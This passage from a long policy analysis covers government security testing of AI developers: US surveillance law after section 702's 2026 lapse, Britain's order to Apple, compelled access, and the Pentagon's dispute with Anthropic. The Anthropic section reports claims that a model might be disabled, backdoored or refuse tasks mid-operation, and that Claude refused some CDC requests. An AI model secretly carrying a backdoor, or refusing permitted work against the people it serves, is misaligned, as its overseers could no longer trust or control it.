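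- **Deletion.** The NSA destroys its copies by a fixed date. Because federal records law may require it to keep some of them, the contract should put those in a sealed file that intelligence staff can't open.
- **Notice.** The NSA tells Larkfield promptly if anyone asks for the findings or uses them for another purpose.
- **Audit.** A cleared outsider checks who opened the files and reports any breach to Larkfield.

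Larkfield would struggle to enforce these terms in court. Companies can sue the United States for breach of contract in the Court of Federal Claims, but that court generally awards money and can't order an agency to stop using information. The agreement must also suggest that both sides expected a breach to lead to payment. In *Higbie v. United States* (2015), an appeals court rejected a claim that officials had broken a promise to keep a mediation confidential, because nothing in the agreement suggested that a breach would lead to payment. Larkfield should therefore ask for a stated sum payable on breach, agreed by an official with authority to commit the agency to pay it.

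Secrecy could defeat the claim anyway. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), a dispute over a cancelled stealth aircraft, the Supreme Court granted neither side relief because a proper trial would have exposed military secrets. Even if Larkfield's contract were public, evidence that the NSA had used the company's network diagram in an operation would almost certainly be secret.

A company may also find it harder to take a complaint to Congress. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) includes a notice about an executive order of 20 November 2026. The order requires federal contractors to tell the White House when Congress asks about their work with the executive branch, and to withhold communications that officials consider privileged. Larkfield should try to get the auditor's right to report to Congress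 into the contract, though the agency might not have the power to grant that right.

Larkfield can enforce some protections without going to court. It can show the network diagram only on its own computers, replace employees' names with numbers, and hold back the next stage of the test until an auditor has checked the previous one. These measures reduce what the NSA learns. They can't do much about a zero-day that the team discovers, so Larkfield also needs to stay free to tell the software's maker about it.

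## American limits on collecting intelligence about US persons

An American company also has protections that don't depend on its contract. In the 1970s congressional investigators found that the NSA, the CIA and the FBI had spied on Americans for political reasons, and Congress responded by limiting surveillance of "US persons". Someone defending NSA assessments could argue from these limits as follows:

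1. Larkfield is incorporated in Delaware, so it is a US person.
2. The NSA may not target a US person without a court order.
3. The NSA therefore can't turn an assessment of Larkfield into espionage.

Larkfield's status as a US person is clear enough. The rule about court orders held with few exceptions until June 2026, when part of the law lapsed. The NSA could learn a great deal from an assessment without targeting Larkfield, so the conclusion wouldn't follow even if the rule had no exceptions.

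### Where the limits come from

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) defines US persons as American citizens, permanent residents, groups made up substantially of either, and corporations incorporated in the United States. It excludes corporations that count as foreign powers, as the *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) from the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a federal watchdog, explains. Foreign shareholders alone don't make a company a foreign power; a foreign government would have to openly direct and control it.

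Title I of FISA covers wiretaps and similar surveillance inside the United States. The government normally has to show a judge of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret, probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Larkfield wouldn't qualify as either just because it had something the NSA wanted, though an engineer who was secretly passing model weights to China might qualify as an agent.

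Section 702, which Congress added in 2008, lets the government collect the messages of foreigners abroad with the help of American communications companies. The court approves the categories of intelligence and the procedures for up to a year at a time, and the agencies then choose the targets, about 350,000 in 2025. The categories are foreign governments and related entities, terrorism, weapons proliferation and, since 2024, drug trafficking. Foreign hackers can fall under any of them. The agencies may not use section 702 to target a US person or anyone inside the United States, or to target a foreigner as a pretext for reading the messages of someone in the United States.

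Most of the NSA's spying abroad falls outside FISA and under Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981. No court supervises that work. The order requires each agency to handle information about US persons under procedures that the Attorney General has approved. For the NSA, these are mainly a 2016 Pentagon manual and the agency's own rules for signals intelligence. The order lets agencies collect foreign intelligence about companies, but it bars the NSA from collecting foreign intelligence inside the United States to learn about the domestic activities of US persons. Of these rules, that ban probably comes closest to directly prohibiting spying on Larkfield.

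### What lapsed in June 2026

Section 702 was due to expire in April 2026. Congress extended it twice for short periods, but on 11 June the House rejected another extension by 218 votes to 198, and the section lapsed the next day. Democrats had objected to Trump's choice of Bill Pulte, a housing regulator, as acting intelligence director, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*.

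The surveillance has continued, because the court had approved another year of it on 17 March and the law keeps such approvals valid until they run out. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reports that Clayton, the current intelligence director, told Congress in November that the lapse hadn't caused a substantial drop in collection, and that deadlock followed. Senator Warner thinks a renewal this year has to be attached to a larger bill, and Senator Durbin doubts that one can pass at all. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes an effort to put the renewal in the annual defence bill. If Congress does nothing before 17 March 2027, the government will generally need a separate court order for each foreigner whose messages it collects inside the United States.

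The lapse also removed a protection for Americans. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) notes that all of FISA's Title VII lapsed, including sections 703 and 704. Since 2008, those sections had required intelligence agencies to get a court order before targeting a US person abroad. The main remaining rule, in Executive Order 12333, requires the Attorney General to find probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent, but it doesn't require a judge's approval. The Constitution still requires such searches to be reasonable, but a federal appeals court held in 2008 that it doesn't require a warrant for them.

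A president can rewrite an executive order without Congress, and the Pentagon can revise its manual with the Attorney General's approval. In June two senior Republican senators asked the administration to draft an order, "if necessary", to fill the gap left by Title VII, and Trump said he was considering one.

### What Larkfield gives up by consenting

Most of these limits apply to surveillance that the target hasn't agreed to, while a company that invites a red team in has agreed to at least some of it. Consent matters in several places:

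- FISA's definition of electronic surveillance largely excludes messages collected inside the country with the consent of one party.
- The Pentagon manual lists consent as a ground for collecting information about a US person.
- FISA's rules on handling collected information protect "unconsenting" US persons.
- A 2014 law generally limits agencies to keeping private messages for five years, but only if they acquired the messages without the consent of anyone taking part.

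The NSA therefore wouldn't need a court order for an ordinary assessment. However, consent to a search covers only what its terms allow. If Larkfield agrees to a test of its storage system and the team copies the chief executive's email, the agency can't rely on the agreement and the usual limits apply. A vague agreement to "security testing of company systems" would leave much more room for argument about its scope than one that lists machines and purposes.

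Consent is harder to establish for customers' conversations, because Larkfield can't normally consent on behalf of the shipping firm that uses its model. Federal law also lets customers sue some providers that improperly disclose their messages. But government lawyers might argue that a conversation with a chatbot has only two parties, the customer and the company that runs the chatbot, so the company's consent is enough. No court appears to have decided this. Larkfield's contract should state that it consents to the team finding weaknesses but not to anyone collecting, keeping or searching customers' conversations for intelligence.

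### A software flaw isn't information about a person

The rules restrict information that identifies a US person. The virtualisation flaw from the earlier example doesn't identify anyone, because it is a fact about a product, and the Pentagon manual excludes references to a product by brand or manufacturer's name from this category. The NSA could find the flaw on Larkfield's machines, remove every mention of Larkfield and use the flaw against a foreign ministry without collecting anything about a US person.

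The open flaw may also put other American companies at risk, but that is a question for the equities process, not for surveillance law.

### Incidental collection

When the NSA targets a foreigner, it also gets the other side of the conversation. If an official at a foreign ministry emails Larkfield about buying access to its model, the agency may lawfully acquire the exchange even though Larkfield is a US person. This is called incidental collection, and three federal appeals courts have held that it doesn't require a warrant under section 702.

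The NSA may then search the messages it has collected. Under the section 702 procedures, an analyst needs a foreign intelligence purpose, specific facts suggesting that the search will retrieve such intelligence, and search terms that avoid pulling in unnecessary material. The terms may identify a US person, and PCLOB notes that in many cases this "US person" is a company or association. So an analyst could search for "Larkfield" without a court order, for example to see whether foreign hackers had discussed breaking into it. That search might well help the company, but the same collection of messages could also show what a foreign customer planned to pay for the model or which rival product the customer preferred.

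Agencies must remove a US person's name from a report unless the person consents, the name is needed to understand the intelligence or assess its importance, or the report passes on evidence of a crime. In a report about the theft of AI models, Larkfield's name would often be necessary. The five-year limit on keeping messages also has exceptions, including for foreign intelligence and encrypted messages.

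An assessment could make these searches more productive, because testers who have learned which engineers control access to the weights know which names and suppliers to search for. Each search would still need a proper purpose, but the rules don't appear to stop an analyst from using knowledge that a colleague gained while defending the company.

### Which companies have to help

Under Section 702, the government can order "electronic communication service providers" to hand over a foreign target's messages. In 2022 the surveillance court ruled that one unnamed company didn't fit the definition, and an appeals court agreed in 2023. Congress responded in 2024 by expanding the definition to include any other service provider with access to equipment that "is being or may be used to transmit or store" communications. It excluded homes, restaurants, community facilities, and hotels and similar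 public accommodation.

That wording is broad enough to cover a data centre, and the New York Times reported in April 2024 that the original dispute was about one. It also seems to cover Larkfield, whose servers store millions of conversations. A developer with a public chatbot might have qualified even before 2024, because the older definition included remote computing services. The government has published nothing that settles how the definition applies to AI companies.

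The Justice Department promised Congress in 2024 that it would use the new category only for companies offering the kind of service in the court case. It has since told PCLOB that it is keeping the promise. The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026) treats this as an answer to critics who feared that the government would conscript small businesses. The promise offers some reassurance, but the government hasn't officially named the service, and a later Attorney General could withdraw the promise. A Senate bill would narrow the definition itself.

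An order of this kind lets the government demand the messages of particular foreigners without making Larkfield itself a target. It doesn't cover the model weights, which aren't anyone's communications. Larkfield can challenge the order in the surveillance court, though that court can also hold it in contempt for refusing to comply. Larkfield is still better off than if a red team copied the same messages unnoticed, because it knows about the demand and can object to a judge. The NSA might prefer to avoid both telling the company and facing a challenge in court.

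### The compliance record

The published error rates are low. From June 2021 to November 2024, the NSA complied with the rules on choosing section 702 targets at least 99.82% of the time. The error rate is the number of incidents in about six months divided by the number of email addresses, phone numbers and similar identifiers under surveillance. If there were 350,000 identifiers, one for each target, an error rate of 0.18% would mean about 630 incidents in six months. Many incidents are late notices or paperwork mistakes, so this total wouldn't mean that the NSA had targeted hundreds of Americans. The rate also doesn't cover spying under Executive Order 12333, or what analysts do with information from an assessment.

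Searches have caused more trouble than targeting. In 2017 the surveillance court criticised the NSA for a lack of candour, after the agency was slow to disclose that its analysts had run forbidden searches for Americans. The FBI had worse problems in later years. It has since cut its searches for US persons from about 57,000 in 2023 to 7,400 in 2025. The Justice Department's inspector general put the FBI's compliance rate at 98.6% for the year to April 2025.

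Those figures may leave out part of what analysts did. The court's ruling of 17 March 2026 reportedly objected to filters that let analysts narrow a large set of results to one American's messages without recording a new search. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, a critic's account, reports that the NSA and CIA used such tools as well as the FBI. PCLOB's staff thought the FBI's filter had probably done little harm to privacy, since the analyst could usually see the same messages already. That may be right about what analysts saw, but without a record an auditor can't tell whom they were looking for. An analyst curious about Larkfield could have used such a filter without the search being counted in the statistics.

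The public can't judge how serious the problem was. The law required the government to publish the ruling or a summary by 13 September, but it had published neither by late October, when two senators complained. CyberScoop had reported in April that the Justice Department was appealing the ruling.

PCLOB, the body that would normally explain such a dispute to the public, has barely functioned since January 2025, when Trump removed its Democratic members. It needs three of its five seats filled to act as a board, and it has one member, Beth Williams, who has publicly urged Congress to renew section 702. Its staff wrote the April 2026 report, and no quorum voted on it. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) covers the doubts this raised. The report's compliance figures are still useful because they come from government assessments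 that predate the dispute, but its conclusions deserve less weight than those of a full board.

Two of the dismissed members sued, and their lawyer argued the case before an appeals panel in November, according to Mathur-Ashton (2026) in *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump*. James (2026) warns in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* that the outcome could affect other agencies. Even if the members win, Larkfield may gain little, because Congress set up the board to review measures against terrorism, and a security assessment of an AI company doesn't obviously count as one.

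### Larkfield in Delaware, London and Singapore

Suppose Larkfield has an office in London and sends an engineer to a conference in Singapore. The table shows what the NSA would have needed in December 2026 to target the office or the engineer without consent, leaving aside emergencies.

| Target | US person? | What the NSA needs |
|---|---|---|
| Larkfield's headquarters in the United States | Yes | A court order |
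| London office, if it is a branch of the Delaware company | Yes | The Attorney General's approval (a court order too before June) |
| London office, if it is a separate British company | No | A foreign intelligence purpose |
| American engineer in Singapore | Yes | The Attorney General's approval (a court order too before June) |
| Indian engineer on a temporary US visa, in Singapore | No | A foreign intelligence purpose |

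The London office's status depends on whether it is incorporated in Britain, which Larkfield's tax lawyers probably decided. Under the Pentagon's rules, a company incorporated abroad isn't a US person even if an American company owns all of it. The NSA may also presume that a person or organisation outside the United States is foreign until it learns otherwise. If a British subsidiary runs the servers that hold a copy of the weights, some of Larkfield's most valuable property is held by a company that American surveillance law treats as foreign. Information about the Delaware parent on those servers would still count as information about a US person, but the NSA could acquire it incidentally while targeting the subsidiary.

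The NSA would generally need a court order to read the Indian engineer's messages while she is in California, but only a foreign intelligence purpose once she is in Singapore. Executive Order 12333 defines foreign intelligence to include information about the activities of any "foreign persons". Section 702 has narrower categories, so her job at Larkfield wouldn't be a sufficient reason to collect her messages under it, but an approach from a Chinese official at the conference could be. Her laptop may hold the same network diagrams that Larkfield refused to let the testers copy.

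Foreigners do have some protection under an executive order of October 2022, though a president could revoke that order too. It requires American signals intelligence to be necessary and proportionate, and limits it to twelve objectives. It also applies broadly the same standards for keeping and sharing personal information to foreigners as to Americans.

### Which conflicts the rules reduce

Surveillance law protects most against the danger that the agency will use its access to collect intelligence. An NSA officer who used the test as cover for monitoring Larkfield's executives would break rules that the agency takes seriously, and might commit a crime. The protection is much weaker for foreign customers, foreign staff and subsidiaries, and weaker still wherever Larkfield has signed a broad consent. Larkfield would also struggle to enforce it. In 2013 the Supreme Court threw out a challenge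 to section 702 because the people suing couldn't show that the government was likely to intercept their messages.

These limits barely affect the other three conflicts. An agency can keep a flaw secret or recommend a weak design without collecting information about anyone. An agency that wants Larkfield's model can bias the grade it gives using only what the company willingly showed it.

A contract could extend the existing rules without much burden on an honest agency. The NSA could agree to treat Larkfield's subsidiaries, foreign employees and customers as US persons who haven't consented, for everything it learns in the test. Its staff already know how to follow those rules, and the agreement would still apply if a president rewrote the executive order.

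## The British order to Apple and other compelled access

A government whose agency has tested a company's defences may later be able to order the company to let officials through them. Suppose a team from GCHQ tests Larkfield's London office and learns that Larkfield encrypts its stored conversations with customers and keeps the keys in one device, which four engineers can use. A year later, the home secretary orders Larkfield to maintain a way for officials to read those conversations. From the test, officials know which device to ask about, roughly what the change would cost and how to respond if Larkfield claims it can't be done. The Counter-Terrorism Act 2008 allows them to reuse the test's findings in this way.

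Lawyers use the term "compelled access" for access that a government gets by legal order rather than by consent. Britain's dispute with Apple is the best-known recent example.

### The order to Apple

In February 2025 the Washington Post reported that the home secretary had secretly ordered Apple in January to provide access to encrypted material in iCloud, its online storage service. The report centred on Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that encrypts a user's backups so that even Apple can't read them. On 24 February Apple began withdrawing the feature from British users, according to Privacy International's *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers*, but the law barred Apple from explaining why.

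American officials objected at once. Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, wrote that such a backdoor would violate Americans' privacy and create a weakness that hostile hackers could exploit. President Trump told an interviewer that he had told the British "you can't do this" and compared the order to something China would do.

Apple took the case to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about British surveillance. The Home Office asked for a hearing that would not appear on the public list. Singh and Johnson (2025), in *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, called that "a truly extraordinary step" and refused the request. In April they also published the names of the parties and the subject of the case. By then, Privacy International, the civil liberties group Liberty and two individuals had brought their own claim. WhatsApp tried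 to join the litigation, warning of a "dangerous precedent", but the tribunal refused (Computer Weekly's *WhatsApp is refused right to intervene in Apple legal action*).

On 19 August 2025 Gabbard announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. Eight days later, the tribunal issued a ruling that described the order as covering iCloud users everywhere. Computer Weekly's *Home Office ‘backdoor’ seeks worldwide access to Apple iCloud users’ data* took this as a sign that Britain hadn't backed down yet. The ruling is weak evidence of that because the judges relied on "assumed facts", which let them discuss the law in public without confirming anything. On those assumed facts, the order reached well beyond Advanced Data Protection to iCloud data in general, but it supported only targeted warrants, not bulk surveillance.

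The Financial Times then reported that the Home Office had issued a second order in September, limited to British users. On 6 October the tribunal dismissed Apple's claim because of a "change in circumstances" (Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor*). Privacy International points out that the public does not know whether "British user" means a citizen, a resident or anyone in the country.

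Apple brought a new claim in July 2026. Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026) ruled on 19 November that the government could no longer refuse to confirm that it had given Apple a notice. *UK can't keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports their finding that ministers, senior officials or advisers had authorised newspaper briefings about the order. Nine months before the ruling, the Information Commissioner had allowed the Home Office to neither confirm nor deny the notice in reply to a freedom-of-information request.

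The judges confirmed only that a notice exists and left its contents secret for now, though some coverage, such as Digitec's *iCloud backdoor*, treats the ruling as confirmation that the Home Office ordered a backdoor. The parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027. Apple will argue, among other things, that the power doesn't extend to interception outside Britain and that ministers can't use it to regulate the security a company offers its customers. The order still stands, and British users still can't turn on Advanced Data Protection (TechRadar's *'A victory for privacy:' UK forced to confirm Apple’s encryption backdoor order*).

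### How a capability notice works

Apple received a technical capability notice under the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*. Such a notice requires a company to be able to help when officials present a warrant or similar authorisation. Officials need that separate authorisation to read a particular person's backups.

Before issuing a notice, the home secretary must consult the company and consider the likely benefits, the number of users, the cost and whether compliance is technically feasible. She must then conclude that the notice is necessary and proportionate. A Judicial Commissioner, a serving or retired senior judge, has to approve it. The commissioner reviews her reasoning by the standards courts apply to government decisions, rather than deciding the question afresh. If the commissioner refuses, the home secretary can ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who heads the commissioners'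 office, to approve the notice.

The notice can require a company to provide facilities, change its equipment, or remove encryption applied by the company or someone acting for it. It can go to a company abroad and require action abroad. It expires after two years unless the home secretary renews it or adds new requirements, and either step needs fresh approval from a judge.

The company and its staff need the home secretary's permission to reveal that the notice exists, and Apple needed that permission to discuss the notice with its own government. Two members of Congress told the tribunal that Britain had let Apple brief the American vice president, the attorney general and their staff, but had forbidden it to discuss the details with Congress.

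A company that objects can refer the notice back to the home secretary, who has to consult a technical board and a Judicial Commissioner before deciding whether to keep it. During the review, the company doesn't have to carry out the parts it disputes. But since Parliament amended the act in 2024, the company can't make changes that would reduce the help it can already give. After the review, it can go to the tribunal, as Apple did.

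### Could Britain order an AI developer to hand over its weights?

Larkfield would probably fall under the act, although no court appears to have ruled on an AI developer. The act applies to "telecommunications operators", which it defines broadly enough to include companies that help people in Britain create, manage or store communications over a network. A chatbot with British users seems to fit. A company that trained models but never offered them to anyone would have a better argument that it falls outside the definition.

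Customers' conversations are the obvious target. Apple could design its backup feature so that it never held the keys, but Larkfield's model normally has to process a question in readable form to answer it. A warrant for one customer's stored conversations could therefore be enough, and officials may not need a backdoor. A notice would matter mostly if they wanted a fast or continuous supply.

The weights are harder to reach because they aren't a message from anyone. But the *Explanatory Note* to the 2018 regulations on these notices lists equipment interference warrants, which permit hacking, among the powers that a notice can support. Under the act, such a warrant can authorise officials to obtain communications, data about equipment and "any other information", which seems to cover weights. Officials would still have to show that taking them was necessary for national security or another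 permitted purpose, and proportionate, which would be difficult if they wanted a good model without paying for it. British courts can enforce a notice against a company abroad only where it relates to interception or to records about communications, so they could enforce a notice to support hacking against Larkfield's British subsidiary but not its American parent.

Under the act, a national security notice can also require an operator in Britain to provide services that help an intelligence service work "more securely or more effectively". The home secretary could conceivably use one to make Larkfield run its model for GCHQ, without GCHQ taking the weights. The notice needs a Judicial Commissioner's approval, and its main purpose can't be something that requires a warrant. Nobody appears to have tested in public whether the power extends this far.

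### American orders to help

The United States has no close equivalent of the British notice. Its government has relied on several narrower laws, and the most famous attempt to apply one of them more broadly also involved Apple.

In February 2016 a federal magistrate ordered Apple to help the FBI unlock an employer-owned iPhone used by one of the attackers who killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. Apple would have had to write software that let the FBI try passcodes by computer, without delays and without the risk that the phone would erase its data after ten wrong guesses. The order was based on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate" to support their other decisions. The Supreme Court had used the act in 1977 to make a telephone company help the FBI record the numbers that suspects dialled.

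Apple argued that forcing engineers to build a tool to defeat their own product went much further than that. A magistrate in Brooklyn rejected a similar request in a drugs case two weeks later. The FBI then got into the San Bernardino phone with the paid outside help described earlier and dropped the case, so no appeals court decided the question.

The Justice Department's inspector general reported in 2018 that the FBI had gone to court before asking all of its own technical staff for help. One official recalled that a colleague was unhappy when the outside solution ended the lawsuit. This is limited evidence, but it suggests that some people in an agency may value a legal precedent more than the data on one phone.

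American wiretap laws also allow assistance orders. A judge who approves a wiretap can order a service provider or landlord to supply the necessary information, facilities and technical help, with as little interference to the service as possible. In 2003 a federal appeals court applied that limit when it ruled that the FBI couldn't use a car's built-in emergency system as a listening device, because doing so would have disabled the service the driver was paying for. Orders under section 702 carry a similar duty to help.

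The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA) places a permanent duty on telephone companies to build their networks so that they can isolate a customer's calls and deliver them to officials who have a court order. Regulators extended the duty to broadband and many internet telephone services in 2005. But the law doesn't let the government dictate a particular design, and a carrier has to decrypt messages only if it supplied the encryption and has the means to undo it. CALEA also exempts "information services", which probably include chatbots. Larkfield therefore doesn't appear to have a duty under American law to build an interception system.

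None of these laws is designed to let a government acquire a company's product. Investigators might obtain model weights as evidence through a warrant or subpoena, but a government that wanted to use the weights would turn to another law, such as the Defense Production Act, which officials threatened to use against Anthropic in 2026.

### Salt Typhoon

Critics of mandated access have long argued that other people will find and abuse any access a company builds for the police. In October 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese hackers known as Salt Typhoon had broken into several American telecoms companies and might have reached their systems for court-ordered wiretaps.

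The FBI and CISA confirmed part of this in November 2024, stating that hackers affiliated with China had stolen customers' call records, compromised the private communications of a limited number of people (mostly in government or politics), and copied information that was subject to court-ordered requests from law enforcement. China denied involvement. The copied information could be extremely useful to a foreign spy service because it might show which of its agents the FBI was watching.

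However, officials don't appear to have confirmed publicly that the hackers got into the networks through the wiretap systems, or that they used those systems to listen to calls. An August 2025 advisory from the NSA, the FBI, CISA and foreign partners suggests they got in another way. It describes hackers exploiting publicly known flaws in routers and other network equipment, and reports no use of zero-days. The carriers would probably have been breached even without CALEA.

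Salt Typhoon therefore supports a narrower claim than critics sometimes make. Mandated access gave the intruders something valuable to steal once they were inside, but it hasn't been shown to have let them in. A Greek case is better evidence of direct abuse. In 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders secretly activated interception functions that Vodafone wasn't using in its telephone exchanges, and tapped about 100 phones, including the prime minister's. That case and the altered constant in Juniper's firewalls make it hard to treat the danger as hypothetical.

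### Three ways in

People often run together three kinds of government access that place very different demands on a company.

| | Mandate to build access | Order to hand over existing data | Voluntary security test |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must the company do? | Keep a working way for officials to get data | Produce particular data it already holds | Only what it has agreed to |
| Can it refuse? | No, but it can bring a legal challenge | No, but it can bring a legal challenge | Yes |
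| What remains afterwards? | An entry point that others may find | The government's copy of the data | The testers' report and memories |
| Example | CALEA | A warrant for one customer's conversations | A partnership under the White House memorandum of June 2026 |

The San Bernardino case falls between the first two columns. The FBI wanted the data on a single phone, but Apple would have had to build new software to provide it, and other investigators would soon have asked for the same software.

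### Does a test make an order more likely?

A government that can compel access doesn't need a security assessment to do so. No public evidence suggests that GCHQ tested Apple's defences before the home secretary issued the notice, or that the FBI tested them before the San Bernardino dispute. In both disputes, officials knew enough from Apple's own descriptions of its products to make their demands. The British procedure also requires the home secretary to consult the company first, so officials can ask about feasibility and cost directly. A company that refuses a test to avoid an order may end up with weaker security and still receive the order.

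This reply is largely right about whether an order will come, but less so about what it will contain. AI developers publish much less about their internal systems than Apple does about encryption. If Larkfield tells the Home Office that it can't separate one customer's conversations from the rest, officials who have read GCHQ's report can name the server where the separation already happens. With only Larkfield's public documents, they may have to accept its claim or settle for less. An American court weighing a request under the All Writs Act considers the burden on the company, and a tester's notes could be useful evidence of that burden. An assessment probably does more to make orders precise and hard to resist than to make them more frequent.

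Tests can also work in a company's favour. If the team recommends that Larkfield delete conversations sooner, and it does, a later order for existing data will produce less. An agency that expected to need those conversations would have a reason not to recommend earlier deletion, which is a milder version of the recovery-key problem.

Larkfield can ask GCHQ to promise that nobody will use the findings to prepare or defend an order. That promise would help by giving the testers a reason to keep the report away from colleagues who work on such orders. But it wouldn't stop the home secretary from issuing an order, since English courts generally don't let ministers surrender powers that Parliament gave them.

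The secrecy duty also complicates testing for a company that already has a notice. Suppose Larkfield has built an access point for Britain and the NSA then tests its network. Larkfield can't explain the access point to the American team without the home secretary's permission. If it steers the team away from that part of the network, the test will miss a likely target for foreign hackers. If it says nothing and the team finds the access point, the Americans will reasonably record it as a backdoor, and Larkfield won't be free to say who asked for it.

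## Anthropic, the Pentagon and the NSA: assessing a supplier

Officials threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic during contract negotiations. A week later, the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. The official who wrote the risk assessment was also negotiating the contract. Within weeks, the NSA, which is part of the same department, was reportedly using Anthropic's most powerful model.

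The Pentagon was deciding whether to trust Anthropic as a supplier, not testing how well the company protects its weights or how well its models can hack. But an agency that assessed a frontier developer's security while buying its models would face the same pressures.

### Two limits on military use

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, in 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the history since then, most of which is undisputed. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. By January 2026 its terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but they had always ruled out mass surveillance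 of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept two, on autonomous killing and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address. The Pentagon replied that the law and the chain of command already set the limits, and that no supplier should have a veto over military operations. Amodei repeatedly offered to help move the Pentagon to another supplier, so the two sides could have parted.

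On 24 February 2026, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree to change its terms of use. If it didn't, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the rest of the government. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government make companies prioritise orders for national defence. He was therefore threatening to treat the same company as either dangerous or indispensable. He doesn't appear to have invoked the act, so no court has had to decide whether it can force a developer to change such terms.

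Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation. Hegseth also barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Government lawyers later conceded that this ban had no basis in statute.

### An assessment by the negotiator

The risk assessment came after the announcement. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, had been negotiating with Amodei since December. On 2 March he completed a four-page memo arguing that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model could contain hidden biases or backdoors.

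Michael also complained that Anthropic wanted a say in operational decisions. He later explained that its leaders had suggested the Pentagon call them for permission when it needed an exception to one of the limits. An Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in one operation, though Amodei told the Pentagon the company had no objection. According to the memo, the risk had grown because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

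Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March. The next morning, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

Pentagon regulations assign this kind of risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence. Michael said his office had taken over the task for AI after a reorganisation and had the necessary expertise. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, found no sign that anyone had amended the regulation or that the intelligence under secretary was unavailable.

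The memo was wrong on its main technical point. Once Claude is running on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic can't see what users ask it, change it or shut it down. The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new version before it replaces the old one. By late March, Michael no longer claimed in his statements to the court that Anthropic could interfere during an operation, and discussed only the risk from future versions. Government lawyers also conceded that Claude was no riskier as a technology than other AI models whose workings nobody fully understands. Anthropic could have corrected the mistake quickly, but it didn't see the memo until after it had sued.

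### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two laws.

| | Defence procurement law (10 U.S.C. 3252) | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (41 U.S.C. 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct creates a risk? | An adversary's | Any person's |
| What conduct counts? | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, extracting data or other manipulation |
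| Which court ruled? | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| What did it decide? | Designation unlawful (27 August) | Designation lawful, by two votes to one (25 September) |

Lin blocked the government's actions in March. In August she ruled that officials had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a fair chance to respond, and misused a law aimed at covert sabotage. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. Thayer (2026) objects in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military user faces when an essential supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology".

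The Washington court gave that uncertainty more weight. In April it refused to suspend the designation. It was reluctant to manage the Pentagon's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September the majority held that training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as "manipulating" it, even if the supplier means well (National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*). Its decision depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it," as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

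The majority was right to worry that a model trained to refuse some requests could refuse one halfway through a mission. The commercial version of Claude did refuse some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. But every major developer trains its models to refuse some things. If that counts as manipulation, the government can treat almost any of them as a supply-chain risk when it dislikes a restriction. Anthropic made a broader version of this argument on 13 October, when it asked the full court to rehear the case (CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*).

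The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case, but as of early December it doesn't appear to have decided. For now, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work. The September ruling doesn't bar other agencies from using Claude.

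### What the NSA was doing with Mythos

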